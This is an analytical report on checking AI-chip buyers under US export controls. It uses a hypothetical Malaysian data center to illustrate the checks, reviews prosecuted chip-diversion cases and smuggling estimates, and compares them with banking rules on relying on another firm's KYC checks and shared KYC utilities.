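The seller needs the address where Merbau will install the servers, which may differ from the delivery address. BIS recommends a written statement from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the site can run servers of this kind. It also recommends that the seller visit the site or send an independent auditor.

Electricity is the hardest part of the story to fake. At about 1 megawatt for 12 million TPP, Merbau's order would need 1.2 megawatts. S&P Global Ratings analyst Clifford Kurz also gives this rate in *"中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*, an article in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. The true figure is probably lower because newer chips do more work per watt. An eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so fifty need around 0.7 megawatts plus cooling. The order is plausible if Merbau's lease gives it a megawatt, but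 if the lease gives it 200 kilowatts, most of these servers must be meant for somewhere else.

Enough power in that hall shows that the chips could run there, but not that they will arrive or still be there in a year.

### What the chips are for, and who else will use them

BIS suggests that the customer state whether it will use the chips itself, keep them in stock, resell them or rent them out as a service. Merbau says it will use 150 chips for its own research and 100 to train a model that reads scans for the Australian hospitals. The Jakarta retailer will use the other 150 for product recommendations.

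The seller can check whether this story fits the customer's business. A need for 400 chips is believable from a medical software company but not from a furniture importer. The seller cannot check much more than that, because the same servers could train almost any model.

So the clients matter more than the stated purpose. The seller, or Merbau on its behalf, has to trace both clients' ownership in the same way as Merbau's. The hospital group is an Australian charity, though the seller should still ask whether the group will license the finished model to a restricted company. The retailer's parent is in Hangzhou, so the retailer is a restricted company. Its 150 chips come to 5.4 million TPP, less than half of the threshold. They are also 37.5% of Merbau's chips, below the older limit of half the compute.

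The 2025 guidance fits this case badly. One assurance BIS suggests is a statement from the cloud provider that it gives no access to these chips for training models on behalf of companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. Merbau cannot sign that with the retailer as a client, even though the November rule would allow the amount of compute involved. BIS also treats it as a red flag if a provider cannot rule out Chinese users. If a seller insists on the standard wording, Merbau must either lie or lose the order. The seller would do better to ask how many chips each client gets, which would tell it more, and to keep the answer as a record of how it resolved the red flag.

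Merbau might instead claim the exemption for recommender systems. Katten advises caution because BIS says in the preamble that operators serving such systems may continue for 90 days and will then need a license, which conflicts with the exemption. A seller that relies on the exemption must also tell BIS who the customer is, how much compute it gets and what checks the seller made. Merbau is below the threshold even without the exemption, so counting the 5.4 million TPP is simpler and safer.

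Neither the seller nor Merbau can see the other tenants in the building. Suppose the retailer's parent in Hangzhou rents 200 B200s from one of them. Those chips add 7.2 million TPP, bringing the group's total to 12.6 million. If BIS treats the building as one data center, it is over the threshold, even though each tenant would think itself well below.

The landlord may not notice this. Landlords of this kind are colocation operators, which supply the building, power and cooling while tenants bring the servers. They may know little about who ends up using the computing power, as Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Most operators in Malaysia have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Malaysia's trade ministry admitted in November that it did not yet have details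 of operators' Chinese customers. It plans to require data centers to disclose their electricity use and how many GPUs under US export controls they import, and to collect customer information in the same way.

Tan wants a confidential channel for operators to report to the authorities. That would help a seller only if the authorities passed some of the information on to it. In the meantime, Merbau could let an outside auditor read its client contracts and tell the seller only the owners' countries and the number of chips each client has. The seller would get the facts it needs, and Merbau would keep its prices and client names private. But the auditor would see only the contracts that Merbau hands over.

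### Who pays

BIS did not cover payment in its 2025 guidance. This is a pity, because a seller has to learn who is paying anyway, and the payer's identity can be revealing.

Diverting chips can be very profitable. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally and reportedly sold for about $2.8 million in China in October, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. At that price, the "rack" is probably a single eight-chip server. Merbau's B200s are an older model and should cost somewhat less, but if they sold at a similar markup, someone who shipped all fifty servers to China could make about $110 million.

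At $600,000 each, the servers would cost $30 million, so the seller should ask how a company founded in 2024 can afford them. A recent investment round or a bank loan would explain it, and Merbau can document either. But if the retailer's parent in Hangzhou has prepaid for most of the servers, the parent might be an indirect buyer under BIS's older control, even though the retailer uses only 150 of the chips.

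The account that pays should be in Merbau's name. If it is, the seller has some assurance, because a bank has already identified Merbau for its own purposes. The seller still does not know who put the money in the account, and a payment from an unrelated company in a third country would be a reason to stop and ask.

### After delivery

Everything so far describes Merbau on the day of the sale. National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures can detect a change of use after the chips arrive.

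For Merbau, the seller can work out in advance which changes would matter. If the retailer's share grew from 150 chips to 201, it would be using more than half the cluster, and at 334 chips it would pass 12 million TPP. An agreed warning at 180 chips would give everyone time to consult a lawyer. A change in ownership matters just as much. If the founder sold his 58% to the Shenzhen company, Merbau would immediately become restricted, with all 400 chips already in place.

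The seller will hear about these changes only if the contract requires Merbau to report them. Katten recommends that data centers ban resale and restricted use in their contracts, keep the right to audit, suspend and terminate, and track compute for each customer group across linked sites. Tracking by group matters because a client can spread its use over several subsidiaries. A chip seller can ask Merbau to put the same terms into its own client contracts.

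An auditor can compare serial numbers and electricity bills with the original order. Fifty busy servers use a lot of power, so a sudden fall in the bill would suggest that the servers are gone or idle. The usage logs show which accounts ran jobs but not who was behind the accounts. A seller that finds a problem can report what it knows, refuse the next order and perhaps withhold support.

### What sellers ask beyond the law

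A customer that meets BIS's requirements may still fail the seller's own conditions. For example, Nvidia has reportedly limited its customers' business with China.

In early November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The newspaper's five sources said the limit covers only future contracts. According to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026), Nvidia's sales and regional teams had passed on the instruction without written notice, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* says that when AFP asked Nvidia about the limit, the company neither confirmed nor denied it, but spoke of the benefits of having the world's clouds run on American chips. World Journal's *Nvidia被指要夥伴「去中化」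 中企客戶比重不能逾半* adds that The Information, a technology news site, described the limit as non-binding guidance that had not yet become a firm rule.

Nvidia has probably told some customers something of this kind, but it is unknown whether the company would refuse an order over it. Buyers can expect a sales representative to raise the question, but there is no published text for them to comply with.

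That makes the limit hard to check. The Standard describes it as a share of services, while TechRadar describes it as a share of revenue. The Jakarta retailer uses 37.5% of Merbau's chips, so Merbau would pass on the first measure, but it would fail on the second if the retailer also provides 55% of its revenue. It is also unclear whether an Indonesian company with a parent in Hangzhou counts as Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* notes that operators would have to start tracking the Chinese share of their business, which would be difficult without knowing which measure to use or which customers count as Chinese.

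Whether Nvidia's limit or the law is stricter also depends on the operator's size. If the share means chips, Merbau could give Chinese companies at most 196 of its 400 under Nvidia's limit, though the 12 million threshold would allow 333. For an operator with 10,000 B200s, Nvidia's limit would allow 4,900, or 176 million TPP, nearly fifteen times what BIS allows without a license. The two limits are equal at about 680 chips, with Nvidia's stricter for smaller operators and the law stricter for larger ones, so meeting one is little evidence of meeting the other.

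TechRadar reports that Nvidia has also tightened its compliance checks this year and cut the number of Asian companies that may buy its AI chips by more than half. A Singapore cloud provider complained that it was hard to find enough customers outside both China and the United States. A company like Merbau could therefore have clean owners, enough power and lawful clients, and still not get on Nvidia's list of approved buyers.

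### What another seller could reuse

Suppose Merbau wants another 200 B200s from a different seller six months later. Some of the first seller's findings would save the second seller work, but others would be out of date or apply only to the first order.

| Finding | How quickly it changes | Who can attest to it | Could another seller reuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence, date of incorporation | Rarely | Company register | Yes, after a quick look at the current entry |
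| Signer's authority | When directors or staff change | Board, company lawyer | Identity yes; authority only if it covers the new contract |
| Screening result | Whenever a list changes | Anyone with the right names | No, but the verified names can be reused |
| Owners and ultimate parent | At any share sale, without notice | Registers for direct owners; an auditor or lawyer for the layers above | Yes, as a dated chart that someone must bring up to date |
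| Control through vetoes, board seats or loans | With any new agreement | Lawyer who has read the agreements | As for ownership, with less certainty |
| Site and power supply | Over years for the building, months for spare capacity | Data center, independent engineer | The building yes; room for the new servers no |
| Stated end use | At any time | Customer, with client contracts in support | No |
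| The customer's clients and their chips | With each new contract | Customer's records, checked by an auditor | No, though the clients' identities may save some work |
| Chinese share of business | With each new contract | Auditor with access to the accounts | Only for a seller that measures it the same way |
| Source of payment | With each order | Paying bank, lender | No |
| Use after delivery | Continuously | Operator, auditor | No |

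Incorporation is the easiest finding to reuse, but reusing it saves the least work, since anyone can look it up in minutes. Reusing the ownership finding would save a second seller the most, because the first seller had to obtain papers from Merbau, its holding company, the fund and the Shenzhen investor, and nobody wants to repeat that for every order. But the ownership finding can go out of date without any outward sign. If the fund sells its 24% to a Chinese buyer, the register will still show Merbau Holdings as the sole owner of Merbau AI. Asking Merbau to certify that nothing has changed would reveal the sale only if Merbau answered honestly.

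The second seller should take over the ownership percentages and supporting papers rather than the first seller's conclusion, because "not a restricted company" answers only one of its questions. With the full ownership chart, the second seller can also answer the Note 3 question and, if the Affiliates Rule returns, work out the total held by listed companies.

The findings about clients have to be made again for the whole cluster. The new order totals 7.2 million TPP, which is not enough to exceed the threshold by itself. But if Merbau gives the retailer 190 of the new chips on top of the 150 it already has, the retailer will have 340 chips, or 12.24 million TPP, which is over the threshold. A seller that asks only about its own 200 chips would miss this, as would the first seller if it never asked again.

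## What known cases of diverted chips and rented compute show about customer checks

Merbau, the company in the example above, answers every question truthfully. In three of the five cases below, prosecutors say people lied about where the chips were going, and in one of them the accused include a co-founder of the firm that made the servers. The quantities in the table come from prosecutors, journalists and researchers, not from verdicts.

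| Case | What was wrong | Quantity | Standing in court | Would a sound identity credential have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in the names of Thai companies, 2023–24 | False identity | 1,250 servers ordered, neither order completed | Three people charged | Perhaps, but the orders failed without one |
| Property company in Tampa, 2024–25 | False identity (a sham business) | 400 A100s shipped | Defendants charged | Probably not |
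| Supermicro servers, 2024–25 | Real buyer passed the servers on | $2.5 billion of servers | One guilty plea; the co-founder denies the charges | No |
| Megaspeed, 2023–25 | Owner possibly hidden | 136,000 GPUs bought, 86,000 counted | No charges disclosed | Only on the question of ownership |
| Rental in Malaysia, 2025 | Nothing, as most firms then read the rules | Enough servers to train AI models | No known case | No |

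### Orders in someone else's name

A California hardware company avoided two bad sales, the first partly by checking who was on an email. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, Tommy Shad English of Atlanta ordered 750 servers from the company in October 2023 for about $170 million. He said he was acting for a firm in Thailand. Six hundred of the servers contained a chip that required a license for export to China, and English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going there. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million toward the order.

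Then he asked the seller to copy two partners into the emails about its compliance review. The seller noticed that one partner's company was based in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was on the list. In February the chip maker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. In April English ordered another 500 servers from the same seller for a second Thai firm, and that deal failed too. Prosecutors charged all three men with conspiracy in March 2026. Their evidence includes group chats in which the men allegedly discussed faked company material and the price of the chips in China.

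If the Thai firms knew nothing about these orders, a credential would have stopped English at once, because he could not have presented it without a firm's secret key. But if someone at a Thai firm had agreed to lend its name, the credential would have been genuine and would not have helped the seller. The attempt to reach the customer directly was the step that counted. The second order also shows why a seller should keep a record of signers as well as companies. Searching for English's name would have turned up the failed order, even if searching for the second firm's name turned up nothing.

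The alleged sham company in Tampa, Florida, would have been harder for an issuer to catch. Prosecutors claim that two men created a fake property company there as a front, Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. They say the scheme sent 400 Nvidia A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two other attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other involving 50 H200s. The U.S. Department of Justice dates the whole conspiracy from September 2023 to November 2025.

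An issuer could have checked the company's registration and directors' names and found nothing false. A sale to a Florida company inside the United States is also not an export, so the seller has less reason to ask questions. The best clue was that a property business had ordered hundreds of data center chips. Asking for the site's lease and electricity contract would probably have exposed the diversion.

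### A real buyer that passed the servers on

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its Taiwan facilities to Company-1, which had them repacked and sent to China. About a fifth of the total, $510 million worth, allegedly went to China in roughly three weeks in April and May 2025.

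Before approving the sales, Supermicro checked documents showing Company-1 as the end user, which prosecutors say the defendants had falsified. In August 2025 it audited a warehouse where Company-1 was supposedly keeping the servers, but the defendants had allegedly filled it with non-working replicas. Sun helped stage replicas again in December and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

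Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea does not prove the $2.5 billion total or the charges against Liaw and Chang. Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and in March prosecutors described Chang as a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its board's investigation found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026).

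An identity credential would not have helped here. As far as the public record shows, Company-1 was a real company that bought the servers, and Supermicro could not have learned from an identity check where Company-1 would send them.

Company-1's physical capacity was the better clue. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI compute, quotes the prosecutors' claim that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so many servers. Epoch AI estimates that the orders contained about 80,000 chips. In eight-chip servers drawing 10 to 14 kilowatts each, those chips would need 100 to 140 megawatts before cooling, as much power as a very large data center uses. Anyone who asked to see Company-1's electricity contract in 2024 should have found the problem.

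Site visits were of limited help. The August audit came three months after the $510 million of servers had allegedly gone, and a visitor who only counts boxes and reads labels can miss a dummy server. An auditor who switched on a random sample of servers and checked each chip's identity electronically would have found the dummies quickly.

Chip location checks could have raised suspicion earlier. A computer at a known place sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and the delay before the answer sets a maximum distance between them. Neither a dummy nor a real server in a crate would answer, so a seller using this method needs a date by which the servers must be running. Long storage is suspicious anyway, because AI chips lose value quickly and few honest buyers leave millions of dollars of them in a warehouse.

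These methods assume that the person reading the results wants to know the truth. Liaw was responsible for business development, and prosecutors say he helped deceive his own company's compliance team. In other cases the exporter itself was at fault. Gerut reports that BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million in February 2026 for illegally shipping chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Evidence about a customer should therefore go to someone who earns nothing from the sale.

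A case in Singapore also involves resale. Prosecutors there say two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A man who was a director of one company and chief operating officer of the other now faces 41 charges. Prosecutors had already charged Aperia and three other firms in July. Aperia's supplier could have fully verified Aperia without learning about either buyer. To detect the resales, it would have needed to see Aperia's resale records or get proof that the servers were running at Aperia's own site.

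A Texas case has gone furthest in court. Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in this case and says that, under the plea deal, they are believed to have reached China. That is about 2% of the chips in the Supermicro allegations.

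### Megaspeed and the question of its owners

Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, is harder to classify because investigators may yet find that it hid a Chinese owner, resold chips, or did neither.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion. Epoch AI quotes a press report that these imports contained at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in storage, in transit, at sites that Nvidia did not count, or in China. Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from none to all of them being in China.

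Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations* summarizes public filings in which a seller could have found several warning signs. Megaspeed was called 7Road International until March 2023. Its only shareholder, Swiftdata, dates from October 2023 and has the same office address. In 2023 Megaspeed had no revenue and $33 million in assets. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes 7Road as a Chinese gaming and cloud company backed by state investors, and says that Megaspeed had committed to buy $2 billion of Nvidia chips by mid-2024. That was about sixty times its assets at the end of 2023.

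So a seller had good reason to ask who was paying. The Financial Times reported that subsidiaries of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, lent Megaspeed money in June 2024 and that Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department investigates Megaspeed over suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips*. A seller that knew of the loan would have looked harder at who controlled Megaspeed, though a customer may have an innocent reason to lend to its supplier.

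The register also shows that Alice Huang stopped being managing director in November 2023, but Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that US and Singaporean officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. A seller that compared the people it dealt with against the registered officers might have noticed the discrepancy.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review of Megaspeed had found no evidence of diversion, and that the company was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS finds that the ultimate owners may have ties to China. Both could be right, since ties to China need not involve Chinese shareholders. But Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia, so Nvidia's review should be given less weight than an outside audit.

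According to the US statement of November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. The public learned of the suspicions later, mostly from newspapers. After a New York Times report in October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate, and Singapore's police said they were already looking into possible breaches of local law, as Cherney reported for Reuters.

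Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips. Malaysia is examining whether Megaspeed's subsidiary there re-exported any, though the prime minister says there is no evidence that chips left the country. US authorities have not disclosed any charges.

A credential with a complete ownership chart would have helped more here than in the other cases. If the chart had shown a parent company in China, the chips would have needed a license. If it had shown owners elsewhere, Nvidia could have sold to Megaspeed lawfully on the usual reading of the rules at the time, even with Alibaba as the main tenant. But the chart would not have accounted for the 50,000 missing chips. An independent inspector would have to do that by matching serial numbers against running machines at every site.

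### A rental that the rules allowed

In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centers there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the finished models home. Fortune says Malaysia's government was checking the report. According to Tom's Hardware, the engineers' company had used a Malaysian data center before, and its Singapore subsidiary had signed the rental agreement. When Singapore tightened its controls, the data center asked the company to register in Malaysia to avoid scrutiny.

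The data center's operator evidently knew that its client was Chinese, so it would have learned nothing new from a credential. In April 2026 Epoch AI still described such rentals as generally permitted, as long as the client was not on a sanctions list and did not use the compute for a prohibited purpose. BIS now disputes that the rentals were permitted at sites where a restricted company was the main user.

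The client's identity matters more now that the November 2026 rule covers rentals like this one. The client has the same ultimate parent whether it registers in Singapore or Malaysia, so a credential naming that parent would make switching countries pointless. The seller would still need the rental contract and usage records to find out how much compute the client can use.

A larger rental is planned. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* cites a New York Times report about A201, a Malaysian data center due to open in 2027. It is meant to hold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers and supply computing power to a Chinese technology giant. If an eight-chip B300 server costs $600,000, even $100 million buys about 1,330 chips, or 72 million TPP, which is six times the threshold. Nobody is hiding the customer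 in this case, and sellers will still need a license for any undelivered servers.

### How many chips are diverted

The known cases are only part of the total, and estimates of the total vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 equaled that of 660,000 H100 chips, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reaches this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts from public allegations of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, and gets a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplies the number of black-market vendors in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000). After allowing for chips that bypass those vendors, it gets about 700,000.

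The first method depends heavily on two unresolved cases. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents in the list of allegations and Megaspeed for 111,000, together 89% of the total. If investigators clear Megaspeed, Epoch AI will have to lower its estimate.

A rough calculation shows that the estimate depends even more on the share of smuggling that comes to light. The middle of Epoch AI's range is 106,000 for Supermicro and 55,000 for Megaspeed, the two big cases. The smaller cases add 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Removing a fifth for unreliable reports leaves about 153,000. The true total is then about 610,000 if a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, 190,000 if 80% has, and 1.5 million if 10% has.

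Epoch AI's middle value for the detection rate is 25%, based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That may be too low for the biggest schemes. A $2.5 billion operation is more likely to be caught than a suitcase of chips because it involves far more people and paperwork. Multiplying it by four assumes that several others of the same size went undetected.

Other estimates are fairly close to Epoch AI's. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later put the running total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The ChinaTalk figure builds on the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI's black-market method borrows from the CNAS model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between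 independent estimates would be.

Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap, but customs records also differ for other reasons, such as offices classifying the same goods differently or recording a different country of origin. Individually documented shipments add up to far less. C4ADS found 50 that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total.

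Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes it and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from all sources, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of that comes from Chinese chip makers and foreign data centers, and smuggled chips are a smaller part.

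## Relying on another firm's customer check: the record in banking

Banks have long wanted to use somebody else's check of a customer instead of repeating it, as Merbau's second seller would want to. Financial law allows this on certain conditions. Some banks have gone further and set up shared services that collect a company's documents once for all of them. Those services have a poor record, which their backers have mostly blamed on high costs and weak demand rather than bad checks.

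### What a bank may take over

Financial law calls the check "customer due diligence", and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) divides it into four parts. The bank identifies the customer and verifies its identity, does the same for the beneficial owner, finds out what the customer wants the account for, and monitors the account while it is open. *Recommendation 17*, the FATF standard as published by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, says countries may let a bank rely on a third party for everything except the monitoring.

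The bank must immediately obtain the information on identity, ownership and purpose, so a statement that the customer passed is not enough. It must also make sure that the third party will provide copies of the supporting documents on request. A public authority must supervise the third party's customer checks. Even then, the bank keeps "ultimate responsibility". If a Danish bank relies on a Norwegian one that overlooked a hidden owner, the Danish supervisor can penalize the Danish bank.

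Under the same rule as banks, a chip seller could rely on another firm's check of a data center's identity, ownership chart and stated business. It would still have to do the hardest part of the check itself, which is finding out how much compute the data center's restricted clients use. That is part of monitoring, which the rule leaves to the seller, and section 744.24 depends on the figure.

According to Better Regulation's *Annex 1 Using another bank, financial institution or third party* (2020), a guideline for bank supervisors, reliance means using a check by a firm that is itself supervised for money laundering. Such a firm normally has its own dealings with the customer and follows its own procedures. A contractor that checks customers on a bank's behalf follows the bank's procedures instead, and the bank treats the work as its own. An auditor that issued credentials to data centers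 would not fit either description well, because it would have no supervisor for this work and would follow a common standard rather than any one seller's procedures.

### The American and European versions

The United States is more lenient toward the relying bank. eCFR's *§ 1020.220 Customer identification program requirements for banks* lets a bank rely on another financial institution for a shared customer if this is reasonable in the circumstances. The other institution must be subject to anti-money-laundering program rules and have a federal regulator. It must also agree by contract to certify every year that it has such a program and will carry out the agreed parts of the bank's identification procedures.

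The U.S. Treasury and the bank regulators proposed this rule in July 2002 and issued it the next year. In their commentary on the final version, they explained that a bank is not responsible if the other institution does the check badly, provided the bank has met all the conditions; otherwise it is solely responsible. An American bank that meets the conditions therefore has a protection that the FATF standard does not offer.

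The paperwork takes some effort. In BankersOnline's *reliance contracts*, a discussion among compliance staff, one banker describes signing a separate contract with each affiliate and taking the wording of the annual certificate from the regulation. This is only one bank's account, and contracts between affiliates are easier because they have the same owner. Twenty unrelated chip sellers would need 190 such contracts to all rely on one another, one for each pair, but only twenty if they relied on a single credential issuer.

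The European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 10, 2027, covers reliance in Articles 48 to 50. It keeps the FATF's division of the check and leaves the relying firm responsible, but it is stricter about paperwork. The two firms need a written agreement, and the firm that did the check must supply copies of its evidence within five working days of a request. A bank generally may not rely on a firm in a country that the EU lists as high-risk.

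| | FATF standard | US bank rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose check a bank may use | A third party under supervision for customer checks | A financial institution with an anti-money-laundering program and a federal regulator | Another firm under the regulation, or under equivalent rules and supervision abroad |
| Access to the records | Information at once, copies on request | No separate condition | Information at the start, copies within five working days |
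| Contract | Not required | Required, with yearly certification | Required in writing |
| Who is liable for a bad check | The relying bank | The other institution, if the relying bank met every condition | The relying bank |

The FATF standard does not require a contract, but countries can require one. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *FC-1.11 Reliance on Third Parties for Customer Due Diligence* does, and it also leaves the relying firm responsible for the customer check.

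All of these rules depend on supervision. A bank can rely on a check by a firm it doesn't know because examiners regularly visit that firm, read its files and can punish it for sloppy work. The examiners also coordinate, as when the staff of seven agencies jointly answered American banks' questions about the identification rule in FinCEN's *Guidance on Customer Identification Regulations*.

Chip sellers have no common supervisor. BIS can refuse a license or fine a seller after a violation, but no agency regularly examines how a server maker in Taiwan or a distributor in Singapore checks its customers. A competitor that relied in 2024 on Supermicro's file on Company-1 would have accepted the allegedly falsified documents in it. An examiner like those who supervise banks might have caught them, though supervision doesn't guarantee that. The lack of a supervisor is a strong reason not to let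 chip sellers rely on each other's checks, and a somewhat weaker reason not to let them rely on an independent issuer that has nothing to gain from the sale.

Reuse has one legal advantage in compute that it lacks in banking, because chip sellers in Taiwan and California both have to satisfy Note 3. The same facts about a customer should therefore serve both sellers. A Danish bank and an American bank, by contrast, answer to different regulators under different laws.

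### Why Singapore gave up

A KYC utility is a shared service that collects and verifies a customer's information once and passes it to every bank that needs it. Singapore tried to build one for corporate customers. In November 2017 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, was working on it with local and foreign banks and expected to have it in place in 2018, according to OpenGov Asia's *MAS working closely with local and foreign banks*.

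A year later the project was on hold. In *Singapore FinTech*, a speech at an industry festival, the authority's head, Menon (2018), reported good progress in harmonizing the banks' procedures and connecting the utility to their computer systems. But he said the utility "was going to cost more than the savings" it would bring. Vixio's *KYC Utilities* attributes the extra cost to the platform, the transfer of existing customer data, and changes to how the banks worked.

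The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Industry Banking KYC Utility Project* gives the banks' own view of what went wrong. They had tried to build one complete solution for every type of client, which made it expensive and hard to bring different banks together. The association suggested starting smaller and dividing up the market. It also told Asian Private Banker that the participants' differing needs had made the process longer and more complicated than expected (*Stakeholders’ “widely divergent” needs were a challenge for halted KYC project*).

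The savings were too small. Technology was apparently not the main obstacle, and neither was a lack of official support, since the regulator and the company registry both took part. Optimists had expected such services to save much more. Euromoney's *Banks join forces to confront due-diligence challenge* reports an estimate that investment banks would save at least 30% by no longer gathering customer information individually. Vixio cites a calculation by the consultancy Capgemini that sharing a record can save up to half of the cost of collecting data, though it calls such figures tenuous. Both estimates leave out substantial costs. A bank that gets the data free must still pay for its share of the utility and decide whether to accept the customer.

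Singapore had more success with individuals. Residents can let a bank fetch their details from government agencies through a service called MyInfo. According to Menon, more than 20 financial institutions were using it for more than 110 services by late 2018, and a customer could open an account instantly. He considered personal KYC largely solved and corporate KYC "far more complex". The government already held verified facts about each resident, so nobody had to pay for a new investigation. No government holds a complete record of who owns Merbau through its holding company, its venture fund and the fund's investors, so someone has to pay for an investigation to establish that.

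Compute has far fewer customers than banking, which makes the cost problem worse. Suppose a shared service for chip sellers costs $5 million a year, and each reused check saves a seller $10,000. A customer that buys from four sellers needs one full check, which is then reused three times, saving $30,000. The service would need 167 such customers every year to break even. A large bank has many thousands of corporate customers, but there may not be many more than 167 companies that buy AI servers on this scale from four sellers in a year.

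A credential would avoid some of these costs. If the customer keeps its own file, nobody has to build a central database or move old records into it. But each seller would still have to change how it works, which was one reason Singapore's project was too expensive.

Compute orders, however, are large enough to support an expensive check. Merbau's fifty servers cost about $30 million, so an issuer could charge $100,000 for a check that includes a site visit and a full ownership search, and add only 0.3% to the price. Saving $10,000 on a repeat check would therefore matter little, but saving time might matter more. If the servers lose a quarter of their value in a year, each week that Merbau waits for approval costs it about $144,000. The best commercial case for a reusable credential in compute is therefore speed, and the customer has the strongest reason to pay for it.

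### The Nordic utility

According to IBS Intelligence's *The rise of the KYC Utility*, five Nordic banks announced a similar plan in May 2018, after a series of money laundering cases in the region. The best known case centered on Danske Bank, one of the five. By July 2019 the group had grown to six banks (Danske Bank, DNB, Nordea, SEB, Handelsbanken and Swedbank) and had founded a joint company with the European Commission's approval under its merger rules. Nordea's *The collaboration of six Nordic banks results in a joint KYC company* (2019) describes a service for large and medium-sized Nordic companies, due to start in 2020.

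The company, later called Invidem, collected information from company registers, stock exchanges and the customers themselves. It verified and packaged this information and sold it to banks, according to BIIA's *Nordic banks agreement on one KYC standard*. Until then each bank had worded its questions differently, so a company with accounts at three banks had to answer much the same questions three times. Invidem's founders avoided part of Singapore's problem by agreeing on one set of questions and leaving out the smallest companies.

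Invidem still took more than three years from the first announcement to begin its service, in September 2021. It signed its first client from outside the founding group in April 2022, according to The Paypers' *Bank-founded KYC service Invidem gets its first non-owner client in the Nordics*. That client was Indecap Fonder, a Swedish fund manager with nine funds and about 33 billion kronor under management. Invidem's six other clients all owned the company. Owners have other reasons to use their own utility, so one small outside client is weak evidence that banks would choose such a service on its merits.

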